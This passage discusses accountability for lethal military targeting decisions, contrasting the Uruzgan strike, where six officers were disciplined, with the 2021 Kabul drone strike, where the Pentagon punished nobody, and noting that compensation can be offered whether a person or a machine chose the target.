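Having people take every step of a decision does not guarantee that anyone will be held accountable for it. In the Uruzgan case, investigators could compare the crew's recorded words with what the analysts had told them, and six officers faced discipline. In the Kabul case, Said found a series of smaller errors by different people but no criminal negligence, and in December 2021 the Pentagon decided to punish nobody. It had offered payments to Ahmadi's family, but a government can offer payments whether a person or a machine chose the target.
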